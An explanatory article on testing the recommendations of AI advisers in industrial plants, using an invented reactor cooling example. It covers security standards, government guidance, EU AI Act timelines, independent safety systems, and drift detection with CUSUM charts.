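# Assurance testing of AI recommendations in industrial control systems

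## What AI advisers do in a plant and what existing security tests check

An AI adviser is software that uses a learned model to recommend actions to the people who run an industrial plant. It may propose a new temperature or flow, rank alarms by urgency, or identify which pump needs maintenance next. Assurance testing means gathering evidence, before and during the adviser's use, that its recommendations are right under stated conditions and that operators are warned when a recommendation may be wrong. Industrial companies already have well-developed security tests for their control systems, but those tests deal with intruders, and an adviser can give wrong advice without any intrusion.

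Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, and industrial control systems are its main part. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, puts the working life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office equipment. A model fitted to last year's data may therefore work beside machinery that goes on ageing for a decade. Owners often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, so a tester can rarely stop the plant to try something out.

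### One reading's path through the plant

In an invented example, a chemical reactor gives off heat, which cooling water carries away through a jacket around the vessel. The reactor overheats if it gets too little water, and the reaction slows down if it gets too much. Operators therefore choose a set-point, or target value, for the controller that regulates the cooling-water flow. The "reactor adviser" recommends that set-point from eight sensor readings: reactor temperature, reactor pressure, feed flow, feed temperature, cooling-water flow, cooling-water inlet temperature, cooling-water outlet temperature, and stirrer-motor current.

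At 14:00 the thermometer in the vessel registers 82.4 °C. It sends the reading to a controller, typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small, rugged computer. In what NIST describes as a control loop, a sensor takes a measurement, the controller uses its algorithm and set-point (the target value) to calculate a correction, and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries it out. One loop in this plant controls the cooling-water flow. If the set-point is 40 cubic metres an hour and the flow meter reads 38, the controller opens the valve slightly. Such loops run in cycles of milliseconds to minutes without human intervention, and they follow their set-points even when those are poorly chosen.

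The value 82.4 also goes from the controller to the operator display and the historian. Operators use the display, also called the human-machine interface, to watch the process and change set-points. The historian is the database that stores the plant's past readings and events.

The adviser takes eight readings from the historian, and its model, a mathematical function, turns them into one recommended flow. Engineers fitted the function's many adjustable numbers to two years of the plant's records. Conventional control logic is easier to check because an engineer wrote the rules and can read them. Thermos (2026) writes in *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, an article from the company Palindrome Technologies, that traditional automation should give repeatable outputs under defined conditions, while AI depends on data quality, model behaviour, operating context and human interpretation,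 all of which can change after deployment.

This time the model returns 46. The operator display shows "Raise cooling-water flow to 46, confidence 93%", and the operator compares this with the rest of the screen and types in the new set-point. The valve opens further, the vessel cools, and the thermometer registers the change. Control engineers often let one loop supply the set-point of another, and here the adviser and the operator together act as that outer loop.

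An independent safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. Owners traditionally kept it physically separate from the control system, though NIST notes that some modern designs exchange information between the two. If the reactor's safety system stops the feed at 110 °C, for example, it would respond to a bad set-point only once the vessel was dangerously hot. It would not respond to advice that spoils batches at 90 °C or wastes water for months.

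### Where AI sits, and how much it may do

Engineers commonly sort plant equipment with the Purdue model, whose levels run from the machinery up to the head office. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) with seven partner agencies. The guidance gives examples of AI at each level, and the right-hand column adds the reactor plant.

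| Level | Typical equipment | Example uses of AI | In the reactor plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models | Thermometer, flow meter, valve |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads | Cooling-water controller |
| 2: local supervisory | Operator displays, supervisory control software | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to operators | The operator's screen |
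| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators | Historian, reactor adviser |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow, analysis of plant data | Production planning |

According to the guidance, predictive models are typically found at Levels 0 to 3 and large language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The reactor adviser runs at Level 3. Its recommendation appears at Level 2 and takes effect at Levels 1 and 0.

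The levels also guide network design. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to a controller. A stricter option is a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. Behind a diode, the reactor adviser could read all the plant data but could not send anything back, so it would need a separate screen in the control room to display its advice. That advice would still affect the valve through the operator, who is authorised to change the set-point, because firewalls do not check the operator's reasons for a change.

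How directly the advice reaches the valve depends on the operating mode. Thermos distinguishes three modes and treats the move from one to the next as a staged transfer of authority:

- In advisory mode the AI only recommends, and the operator types in 46 or leaves the set-point alone.
- In supervisory mode it acts after human approval or within set limits. The reactor adviser might write the new set-point itself once the operator presses "accept", or move it freely between 38 and 50.
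- In autonomous mode it acts by itself, perhaps every minute, and the operator watches.

The boundaries are less clear in practice than on paper. If an operator accepts every recommendation within two seconds, the system is advisory in name only. The time available to check a recommendation also varies. In an invented case in the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, a maintenance adviser is meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, which gives an engineer weeks to inspect the machine. The reactor operator has minutes. The agencies warn that where AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it.

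### What security testing covers

The agencies' guidance distinguishes safety from security. Safety means that the plant does not hurt people or damage property, while security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. Security testing covers the second. According to Thermos, security tests in OT usually target access control, segmentation (the separation of networks), configuration, communications and system hardening (removing or locking whatever an attacker could use).

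A tester checking the reactor adviser would try default passwords and forgotten accounts, attempt to reach the cooling-water controller from an office laptop, look for open ports and missing patches, and try to alter a reading on its way to the historian. The tester might also run a penetration test, attacking the system as an intruder would. NIST urges care with penetration tests because OT is highly sensitive to timing and a test can disturb the process. It suggests testing on a replica or during a planned outage. NIST also recommends independent penetration testers but leaves them out of its baseline, even for high-impact systems, because a plant may be unable to find outsiders with the right skills. The owner learns from these tests whether someone can get in, move around or change something.

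The main standard for organising security work in industrial control systems is ISA/IEC 62443, a series developed jointly by the International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISASecure's *Quick Start Guide* explains that both bodies sell the documents, with identical technical content. The series divides the work among the plant's owner, the engineers who assemble the system and the suppliers of its components.

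The owner runs the security programme, which Part 2-1 covers. ISA (2025) announced a new edition of that part. Automation World's *ISA Releases New Cybersecurity Guidance for Industrial Control Systems Protection* describes a later technical report on building, validating and maintaining a plant's protection scheme.

System design starts from Part 3-2. As IEC describes it, engineers divide the plant into zones, which are groups of assets sorted by risk, and conduits, which are the communications between zones. The reactor's controllers might form one zone, the safety system another, and the historian and adviser a third. Engineers then give each zone and conduit a target security level based on the threat it faces. Level 1 means protection against casual or accidental violations, and Level 4 means protection against attackers with sophisticated means and extensive resources. Part 3-3 lists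 what a system must do to reach each level, under seven headings: identifying users, controlling what they may do, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability of resources. All four levels grade resistance to people and don't cover the quality of a recommendation.

Suppliers have their own duties under Part 4-1 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2018), which covers the product life cycle: security requirements, secure design and coding, verification, defect and patch handling, and end of life. Part 4-2 lists technical requirements for components, and CLC/IEC (2025) added a method meant to make evaluations against that list repeatable.

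The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source project that maintains a Linux base for industrial equipment, had the inspection company Bureau Veritas examine its software. CIP reports that vulnerability testing involves checking compiled software for known flaws, sending it unexpected inputs (fuzzing), analysing its attack surface and searching for insecure libraries. Bureau Veritas found no critical vulnerabilities in that round. It also ran penetration tests, which are part of the same life cycle but which CIP describes separately.

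Fuzzing is the closest of these tests to a test of advice, but it does not check whether the advice is right. A fuzzing tool might send the reactor adviser a temperature of minus 40,000, or a string of letters, while the tester watches for a crash or a security hole. A reading of 79 °C from a vessel that is at 82 °C is well-formed input, so a tester looking for crashes would have no reason to examine the resulting recommendation. The security definition of "integrity" does not cover this error either. Data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authority, so readings from a thermometer that has drifted by three degrees still meet the definition.

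Security guidance recognises that false information can mislead operators. NIST includes "inaccurate information sent to system operators" in its list of possible incidents, but it mentions only an attacker's purposes for sending it, which are to hide unauthorised changes or to provoke a wrong action.

### How a secure adviser gives bad advice

Suppose the reactor adviser passes every security test. Nobody can log in without authority, office machines cannot reach the controller, every zone meets its target level, and the penetration testers find nothing. Thermos argues that such a system may still produce unsafe or misleading recommendations if the model drifts, if operating conditions differ from those of training and validation, or if confidence information is incomplete. This argument rests on reasoning, without evidence from a test or incident. Still, it is easy to imagine these problems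 in the reactor, along with a misleading display.

Drift is the loss of a model's accuracy after deployment because the plant, its sensors or its inputs have changed. For example, scale builds up inside the cooling jacket over eighteen months, so the same flow of water carries away less heat. The model was fitted to records from a clean jacket, so it recommends 42 cubic metres of water an hour when the reactor now needs 48.

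The plant can also leave the training range, the combinations of conditions that the training data covered. In the two years of records, cooling water arrived at 8 to 22 °C, but a heatwave now raises it to 27 °C. The model still returns a number to the usual decimal place, even though its training data included no water that warm.

The 93% figure reflects how closely the model matched past records. It does not account for the feed-temperature transmitter that failed forty minutes ago, whose last value the data historian keeps repeating. An operator may well assume the figure covers everything.

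Sometimes the model's recommendation is correct when it is made, but the display keeps showing it after conditions have changed. For example, the adviser recommends 46 at 14:00, and the feed flow jumps at 14:05. At 14:10 the screen still shows 46 without a timestamp, so the operator enters a value that suited the reactor ten minutes earlier.

All four happened here by accident, but an attacker could produce much the same results. An intruder who replays old values freezes a reading just as a broken transmitter does. Someone who corrupts historian records before engineers refit the model, or tampers with a supplier's update, can make the model as inaccurate as scale in the jacket can. Thermos lists stale data, abnormal process conditions, deliberate manipulation and supplier changes as possible causes of a single unsafe recommendation. The operator may see exactly the same text in each case.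 Thermos adds that the consequences may appear in product quality, equipment reliability or safety margin without any conventional security alert.

A tester can feed the adviser a frozen reading and see how it responds, whatever caused the reading to freeze. The cause still determines whether the plant needs a technician to fix a failed transmitter or an incident response team to deal with an intruder. Security tests also remain necessary for the advice itself, because an adviser that takes its readings from a compromised controller is unlikely to be right, however good its model. *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports an August 2026 warning from US agencies that attackers were using AI to generate exploitation scripts for Siemens S7 controllers, which plants in water, energy and other sectors use.

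## What the guidance and standards ask for, and why

An owner who wants to test an AI adviser's recommendations as well as its defences can consult a testing firm's framework, guidance from nine government agencies, and an unfinished body of standards and law. These sources largely agree on what an owner should check. They offer reasoning and rules rather than trial results, and they seldom specify how often the advice has to be right.

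### Thermos's four checkpoints

Thermos argues for testing advice as well as security in a white paper that expands on the article. Testers must find out whether the AI stays dependable when its inputs, its assumptions or the state of the process depart from the expected range. They must check how it responds to late or missing readings, and whether manipulated inputs can shift its advice without setting off a security alarm. They must also check whether operators can see its limits and can override it or switch to manual.

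Thermos sorts the necessary evidence into four checkpoints:

- **Architecture and control verification.** Engineers enter the AI in the plant's security plans. For the reactor adviser, that means recording its link to the historian, the server that holds the model and the supplier's route for updates, with access rules for each.
- **Operational behaviour validation.** Testers check accuracy, consistency and the operators' understanding of the output under representative conditions. The reactor adviser would need trials in summer and winter, with a clean jacket and a scaled one.
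- **Adversarial testing.** Testers try to mislead or degrade the AI with stale data, altered sensor values, broken communications or a tampered model. Thermos includes abnormal process states here, so this checkpoint covers accidents as well as attacks.
- **Deployment assurance with continuous monitoring.** After installation the owner tracks drift, data quality, software updates and changes in how far operators rely on the advice.

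A company could complete the architecture checkpoint without examining any of the AI's recommendations, so the evidence about its advice comes from the other three checkpoints. Thermos calls for more of this evidence where a wrong output would do more damage. Periodic review may be enough for a low-impact adviser. Where the consequences are moderate, operators should confirm each action or the AI should keep within set limits. Where they are severe, Thermos calls for a manual override, a fallback, conditions for stopping and independent validation before the AI acts by itself.

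The white paper sets no pass mark, so the reactor's owner would still have to decide how large an error in the recommended flow is acceptable and how many conditions to try. It also contains no test results. Palindrome sells laboratory testing, product certification and assessments against ISA/IEC 62443, so it has a commercial interest in the independent testing that Thermos recommends. The distinction between security and dependability is sound without data, but data would be needed to show whether these checkpoints would catch bad advice that a plant's existing engineering reviews miss, and Thermos offers none.

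### What the government agencies ask of owners

The Purdue-level examples in the previous section come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and eight other agencies published on 3 December 2025. It lists ten risks of AI in OT, six of which directly concern the quality of advice or how operators use it.

| Risk | What the agencies warn of | Effects they list |
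|---|---|---|
| Data quality | A model can be only as good as its training data, and good sensor data is hard to collect | Less safety and availability |
| Model drift | Accuracy falls when new data or a changed process departs from the training data | Lost productivity, less safety and availability |
| Lack of explainability | Engineers struggle to diagnose errors or audit the system | Slower recovery, safety risks |
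| Operator cognitive load | False alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes | Lost availability, safety risks, financial loss |
| AI dependency | Operators miss what the AI misses, and lose the skill to run equipment without it | Dependence on the technology, harder troubleshooting |
| Reliability | AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions, and may invent plausible falsehoods | Unsafe conditions, equipment damage, production halts |

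The other four are cybersecurity, regulatory compliance, interoperability and complexity. The agencies do not estimate how likely any of the ten is. An owner can use the list to check for omissions, but not to decide what to test first.

On reliability, the agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because it can fabricate information. They do not define a safety decision. Shutting down the reactor is clearly one. Lowering the cooling-water flow to improve the yield is harder to classify, because it serves production but also brings the vessel closer to its temperature limit.

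The agencies also want owners to set thresholds for returning a plant to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements, but they suggest no values. The reactor's owner might suspend the adviser if its recommended flow is wrong by more than three cubic metres an hour on two days in one week. To apply that rule, an engineer has to work out afterwards what flow the vessel needed. The guidance's monitoring example, a statistical check that flags unusual predictions from a maintenance adviser, would not provide this information. If the reactor's adviser kept recommending 42 cubic metres an hour while scale built up in the jacket, such a check would find nothing unusual.

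CISA and its partners acknowledge that current international AI standards are broadly aligned to IT environments, and that AI may not meet the safety standards required in OT. They recommend three documents from the European standards institute ETSI, all about securing AI. More usefully for behaviour testing, they want suppliers to tell customers about any sign that an AI can give improper advice.

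The guidance is voluntary. Its named contributors include the oil company BP and several firms that sell security products, among them Darktrace, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks.

### The generator example

In the agencies' hypothetical generator example, the company will consider its AI maintenance adviser successful if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness (a combined measure of availability, speed and quality) improves by 10%. None of these targets directly measures whether the adviser's recommendations were correct.

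A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. A company has 50 generators, of which ten fail each year. Each failure causes 40 hours of downtime and costs €100,000, so the yearly total is 400 hours and €1 million. The company installs an adviser, which flags 16 generators in its first year. Five are about to fail and eleven are healthy. The adviser misses the other five failures. Each planned repair takes six hours and costs €20,000.

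Downtime is now 296 hours, down 26%, with 96 hours for planned repairs and 200 for the missed failures. Costs are €820,000, down 18%, with €320,000 for the repairs and €500,000 for the failures. The company has met its targets for downtime and cost even though its adviser missed half the failures and was wrong in 11 of its 16 warnings. Conversely, an adviser that is right every time will not reduce downtime if the maintenance team has no spare parts.

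The fictional company requires "reliable predictive failure detection" and rare erroneous alarms, but it sets no figure for either. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies tell owners to understand how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the rate of true positives. In the fictional case, those counts would have exposed the problem at once. They are harder to obtain in practice, because once a crew has overhauled a flagged generator, nobody can observe whether it would have failed. The crew would have to inspect the parts it removed and record whether they were worn.

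### NIST's plan and the functional safety standards

*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would apply NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to that field. Several of its examples concern how a system behaves. In one, users watch a plant-monitoring system for changes "outside verified regions of validity", which is close to a tester's idea of leaving the validated range. In another, an optimiser degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts its human supervisors. In the reactor, such a system would give a warning when cooling water arrives at 27 °C, instead of a recommendation that looks like any other.

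In the concept note, dated 7 April 2026, NIST states its intentions and asks for help, including reports of gaps in existing guidance. NIST's *Concept Note* web page has the document and a mailing list, but NIST does not appear to have published a draft profile by early December 2026. It had already released a preliminary draft of a separate cybersecurity profile for AI, which it announced in *Comment & Save the Date Now!* ahead of a workshop in January 2026.

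Another group of standards concerns functional safety, the part of plant safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to design safety functions. The reactor's fixed shutdown at 110 °C is one such conventional function. Its engineers have to show that the shutdown works, which they can do without knowing whether the adviser's everyday set-points are good.

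TR 5469 is a technical report that provides guidance, while a new series, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the series is being developed because existing functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, Part 1 will contain the requirements, for use alongside the existing standards. BSI adds that the document covers, in general terms, how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The series was still in preparation in spring 2026, when voting on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, the volume of worked examples, closed on 11 April.

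Thermos proposes applying the existing concepts of the ISA/IEC 62443 series to AI. Data pipelines, model stores and operator interfaces would get zones, access controls and responsible suppliers like any other part of the control system. Thermos accepts that this does not replace AI-specific validation. The white paper also briefly covers using AI to apply the standard, citing research in which language models helped with IEC 62443 risk assessments. Thermos notes that the resulting drafts can differ in how finely they divide a plant into zones and in the security levels they assign. Experts therefore need to review them before anyone bases a design on them.

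### What EU law requires, and when

Articles 9 to 15 of the EU's AI Act set requirements for risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements come closer to behaviour testing than most security standards do, but they apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain when an AI system is classified as high-risk. A system can qualify because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is such a product itself. According to the Commission's page for the draft, the law must also require an outside body to assess the product. A system can also qualify if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. For infrastructure, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard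 lists these uses as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

That list includes waterworks but not chemical reactors. The owner of a waterworks would still need to decide whether an adviser counts as a safety component. An adviser that schedules pump repairs to save money might not count as one, even though a missed failure could interrupt the water supply. The Commission's guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

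An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has also changed the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the duties for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

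Late standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

Machinery has a separate timetable. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) objects that the Omnibus took machinery and its AI safety components out of the directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to put AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead. Manufacturers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but the paper points out that a standard cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and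 keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

### Extending the security programme

An owner who has to act before these rules are complete could start with the existing security programme. Its staff already keep an equipment inventory, manage changes, question suppliers and investigate incidents, and they know how readings reach the AI adviser. CISA and its partners also recommend adding AI to existing risk assessment processes. An adviser left out of the security programme may be treated as office analytics, with nobody at the plant responsible for it.

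Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, give a reason to act quickly. They compare the spread of AI in US infrastructure with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect safeguards to become difficult and prohibitively expensive to add once AI is built into operations. This historical comparison does not measure the cost of waiting, but it favours using an existing organisation.

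A security engineer can establish that nobody altered the reading of 82.4 °C, but judging whether 46 cubic metres an hour is the right flow for a scaled jacket requires a process engineer's knowledge. The security programme could therefore schedule the tests, keep the records and block unapproved model updates, provided that process engineers define the right answers.

### Relying on independent safety systems

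Safety engineers have long protected plants from equipment they do not fully trust, and some would treat AI the same way. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) explains how this could work in nuclear power. Bye works at the Halden project in Norway, which studies how people and technology operate nuclear plants.

Nuclear regulators define risk by what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. Bye argues that engineers can address the first two by confining an AI to a few known inputs and outputs and testing it for its intended use. Back-up safety systems address the consequences. Bye mentions a machine-learning controller for the level of a tank in the chemical industry. A conventional controller was unsuitable there, but the machine-learning one worked perfectly once trained. With separate protection in place, the claim that the plant is safe can rest on the conventional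 equipment.

This helps greatly in practice because nobody has to explain the model's inner workings or show that it almost never errs. Nuclear process control requires failure rates of roughly one in a million, according to Bye, while AI engineers may speak of answers that are correct 94% of the time. Proving that a switch opens at 110 °C is much easier than making a model that reliable.

A stricter owner would keep AI out of the control loop. Bye defines the loop as everything that directly influences the plant's state in real time, including human operators, so the reactor adviser is in the loop even without write access to the valve. To take it out, the owner would have to restrict it to offline work, such as drafting a maintenance plan that engineers have days to check.

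Below 110 °C, bad advice from the reactor adviser can still spoil batches and waste cooling water, even if the safety system works exactly as designed. Using an unnecessary four cubic metres an hour would waste 32,000 cubic metres over 8,000 hours of operation. Thermos also mentions damage to environmental performance and continuity of service.

Keeping the service running matters most where a shutdown itself causes harm. A reactor is usually safe once its feed stops, but a town still needs water after a pumping station has shut down safely. A safety system that protects the pumps by stopping them does not prevent the loss of supply. Pendleton and colleagues warn that if an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, customers might lose power and water.

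Bad advice can also raise the risk of the very accident that the safety system is there to prevent. Engineers estimate the frequency of such an accident by multiplying how often the process needs the safety system by the probability that the system fails when needed:

accident frequency = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the reactor's safety system fails once in every 100 demands. If the vessel reaches its 110 °C limit once in ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or one accident in 1,000 years. If poor set-points bring the vessel to the limit once a year, the rate rises tenfold to 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 per year, or one accident in 100 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed.

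Another weakness Bye identifies is that maintenance can introduce hidden faults that affect safety. A hidden fault in a shutdown valve remains until someone tests the valve. If such faults arise at a rate of 0.02 a year and technicians test once a year, each fault lasts half a year on average, and the probability that the valve fails when needed is about 0.02 × ½ = 0.01. If a maintenance adviser recommends testing every two years and the engineers agree, the average fault lasts a full year and the probability doubles to 0.02. With the valve needed once a year, that means one accident every 50 years on average. The adviser in this example runs offline, with no connection to the safety system, and the engineers have plenty of time to review its recommendation.

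Independent protection is still the best defence against the worst outcomes, because it doesn't require anyone to predict how the AI will fail. But the owner has to check the assumptions behind it by counting how often the safety system acts and ensuring that the AI can't influence how often that system is tested. Protecting against spoiled batches and lost supply requires testing the AI's advice itself.

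### Testing the operator and the AI together

Bye goes beyond confinement and concludes that AI should not enter the control loop without human oversight, and that engineers should design the operator and the AI as a team and test them in simulated conditions before the plant uses them. Bye bases this on the difference between trustworthiness, a property of the system, and trust, a state of the user. An operator may trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right, and a model's accuracy score does not measure either problem.

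Suppose two AI advisers are each tested on 100 cases. Adviser A is right in 95, but its display gives no hint of trouble and operators accept all five bad recommendations. Adviser B is right in only 90, but it marks stale readings and unfamiliar conditions, and operators catch eight of its ten errors. If they correct those eight and do not reject any good advice, the plant gets five bad set-points from A and two from B. A test of the models alone would have favoured A. Experiments with operators can show whether people catch errors at such rates.

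Bye would derive the requirements from the user and the purpose of the output, and apply them whatever technology produces it. A reactor operator needs different information from a maintenance engineer, who has much more time to check the output. Bye also suspects that AI may not introduce new kinds of human failure compared with other automation, in which case existing methods for analysing human reliability would work. Functional safety standards could still need new material on AI, because they deal mainly with equipment.

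Joint tests take up trained operators' time and need a simulator that behaves like the plant. A crew that knows it is in a trial may also examine every recommendation more carefully than a tired crew would at four in the morning. Bye asks whether people can still intervene after long periods of monitoring, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will have the skill to intervene. A two-day trial before installation cannot answer these questions, so the owner would have to bring operators back to the simulator every year or so and have them run the reactor without the adviser.

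## Theory: detecting drift and operation outside the training range

A simulator trial tests the operators and the AI adviser as they are at the time of the trial. The plant keeps changing afterwards, so the owner also needs checks that run continuously. Some of these checks compare past recommendations with what the reactor turned out to need. Others use only the sensor readings to test whether the training data covered the current conditions.

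### Changed inputs and changed answers

Let x stand for the reactor adviser's eight readings and y for the cooling-water flow that the reactor needs. The probability of finding a given x together with a given y has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) is how often those readings occur, and P(y|x) is how often the reactor needs that flow when they do. Suppose cooling water arrives above 18 °C in 20% of hours, and the reactor needs more than 45 cubic metres an hour in 80% of those. Then warm water and high demand occur together in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all hours.

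Either factor can change. A hot summer might raise the share of warm hours from 20% to 40%, which alters P(x). Scale in the cooling jacket might raise the 80% to 95%, which alters P(y|x). *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) follows common usage in calling a change in the inputs virtual drift and a change in the relation between inputs and outcome real drift. Theorists call any such change drift, even if the adviser remains as accurate as before.

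A new feedstock that merely arrives warmer causes virtual drift, because the right flow for each set of readings stays the same. If it also gives off more heat per tonne, and no sensor measures that, it causes real drift as well. Soft sensors are models that estimate quantities a plant cannot measure continuously. *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019) lists raw materials, catalyst deactivation, fouling and the seasons as reasons they lose accuracy. Some of these changes are abrupt, while others, such as fouling, build up over months.

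The right response depends on which factor changed. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) recommends retraining after real drift. After virtual drift the model may still be right, and retraining wastes measured outcomes. Oda adds a case called "incomparable", in which old and new readings barely overlap. For example, the reactor's records contain no readings with water at 27 °C, so nobody can tell from them whether the old relation still holds in a heatwave. Oda recommends collecting data in this case. In a plant, a physical repair may also be possible. Cleaning the jacket restores the old relation, so the model needs no retraining.

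### Why input checks can miss a fouled jacket

A simpler adviser might receive only three readings: feed flow, feed temperature and cooling-water inlet temperature. None of them depends on the state of the jacket. A reactor with a clean jacket and one with a scaled jacket could produce identical readings for a month, and any check that used only those readings would give the same results for both.

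*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) states this in general form. Any statistic a monitor calculates from x is a function of x, so if P(x) stays the same, so does the statistic's distribution. More data or a better algorithm cannot change this.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) swapped the correct answers in ten datasets and left the inputs alone. The models' accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of the datasets the input monitor did no better than when nothing had changed. It did somewhat better on the tenth because the sampling procedure had slightly disturbed the inputs.

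The real reactor adviser is better placed to detect scale than the three-reading one because it also receives the reactor temperature, the cooling-water flow and the outlet temperature, and scale changes how these move together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls a change in both factors mixture drift, and says it can be detected without outcomes. An owner can therefore expose some hidden changes by adding a sensor. The engineer would still not know from an alarm based on the readings how much water the scaled jacket needs.

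Input checks also raise alarms over harmless changes. Suppose the adviser is badly wrong in 20% of warm-water hours and 2% of all others. With warm water in 20% of hours, it is badly wrong 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6% of the time. If the warm share rises to 40%, the error rate rises to 9.2%, and if the warm share falls to zero, the error rate falls to 2%. Both shifts are the same size, but only the first makes the adviser less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in general, the change in accuracy depends entirely on how far the shift adds or removes cases that the model gets wrong.

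### Adding up the errors

Detecting real drift reliably requires outcome data. Suppose the laboratory analyses a product sample every eight hours, and an engineer uses the result to calculate the flow the reactor needed. The error is the needed flow minus the recommended flow. While the jacket was clean, the errors averaged zero with a standard deviation of two cubic metres an hour. Dividing each new error by two gives e(t), the error in standard deviations.

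A single error of one standard deviation means nothing, since about a third of ordinary errors are at least that large. Ten in a row with an average of one mean a good deal. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, collects this evidence in a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h

*Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture course (Bourazas, 2026), explains why the chart subtracts an allowance k and resets negative totals to zero. A plain total of random errors wanders further from zero over time. Subtracting k pulls the total down while the adviser is working properly, so only a lasting error can keep pushing it up. Resetting a negative total to zero stops months of good results from masking a new fault. The best k is half the size of the shift to be detected. With that k, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects the shift sooner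 on average.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the test is tuned to a lasting error of one standard deviation. Here the reactor begins to need about two cubic metres an hour more than the adviser recommends:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error e | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Total S | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

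The alarm comes at the tenth sample, although no single error reaches two standard deviations. Each sample adds 0.5 on average, so climbing from zero to five should take about ten samples. The approximation in Bourazas gives an average of 10.3 samples, or three to four days.

The same approximation gives about one false alarm every 938 samples, or roughly ten months, for a test that checks only for too little water. Adding a second total to check for too much water raises the rate to about one every five months. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, an article from a maker of statistics software, compares the two-sided test with a simple limit of three standard deviations on each sample. The times below are its figures converted using the reactor's eight-hour sampling interval.

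| Lasting error in the advice (m³/h) | Simple limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 samples, 123 days | 465 samples, 155 days |
| 1 | 155 samples, 52 days | 38 samples, 13 days |
| 2 | 44 samples, 15 days | 10.4 samples, 3.5 days |
| 4 | 6.3 samples, 2 days | 4.0 samples, 32 hours |
| 6 | 2.0 samples, 16 hours | 2.6 samples, 21 hours |

The simple limit detects very large errors slightly faster, and Bourazas notes that plants often run both. Lowering h gives quicker warnings but more false alarms. At h = 3.5, the one-sided test detects the two-cubic-metre error in about seven samples instead of ten, but false alarms occur every 200 samples, or about every 67 days.

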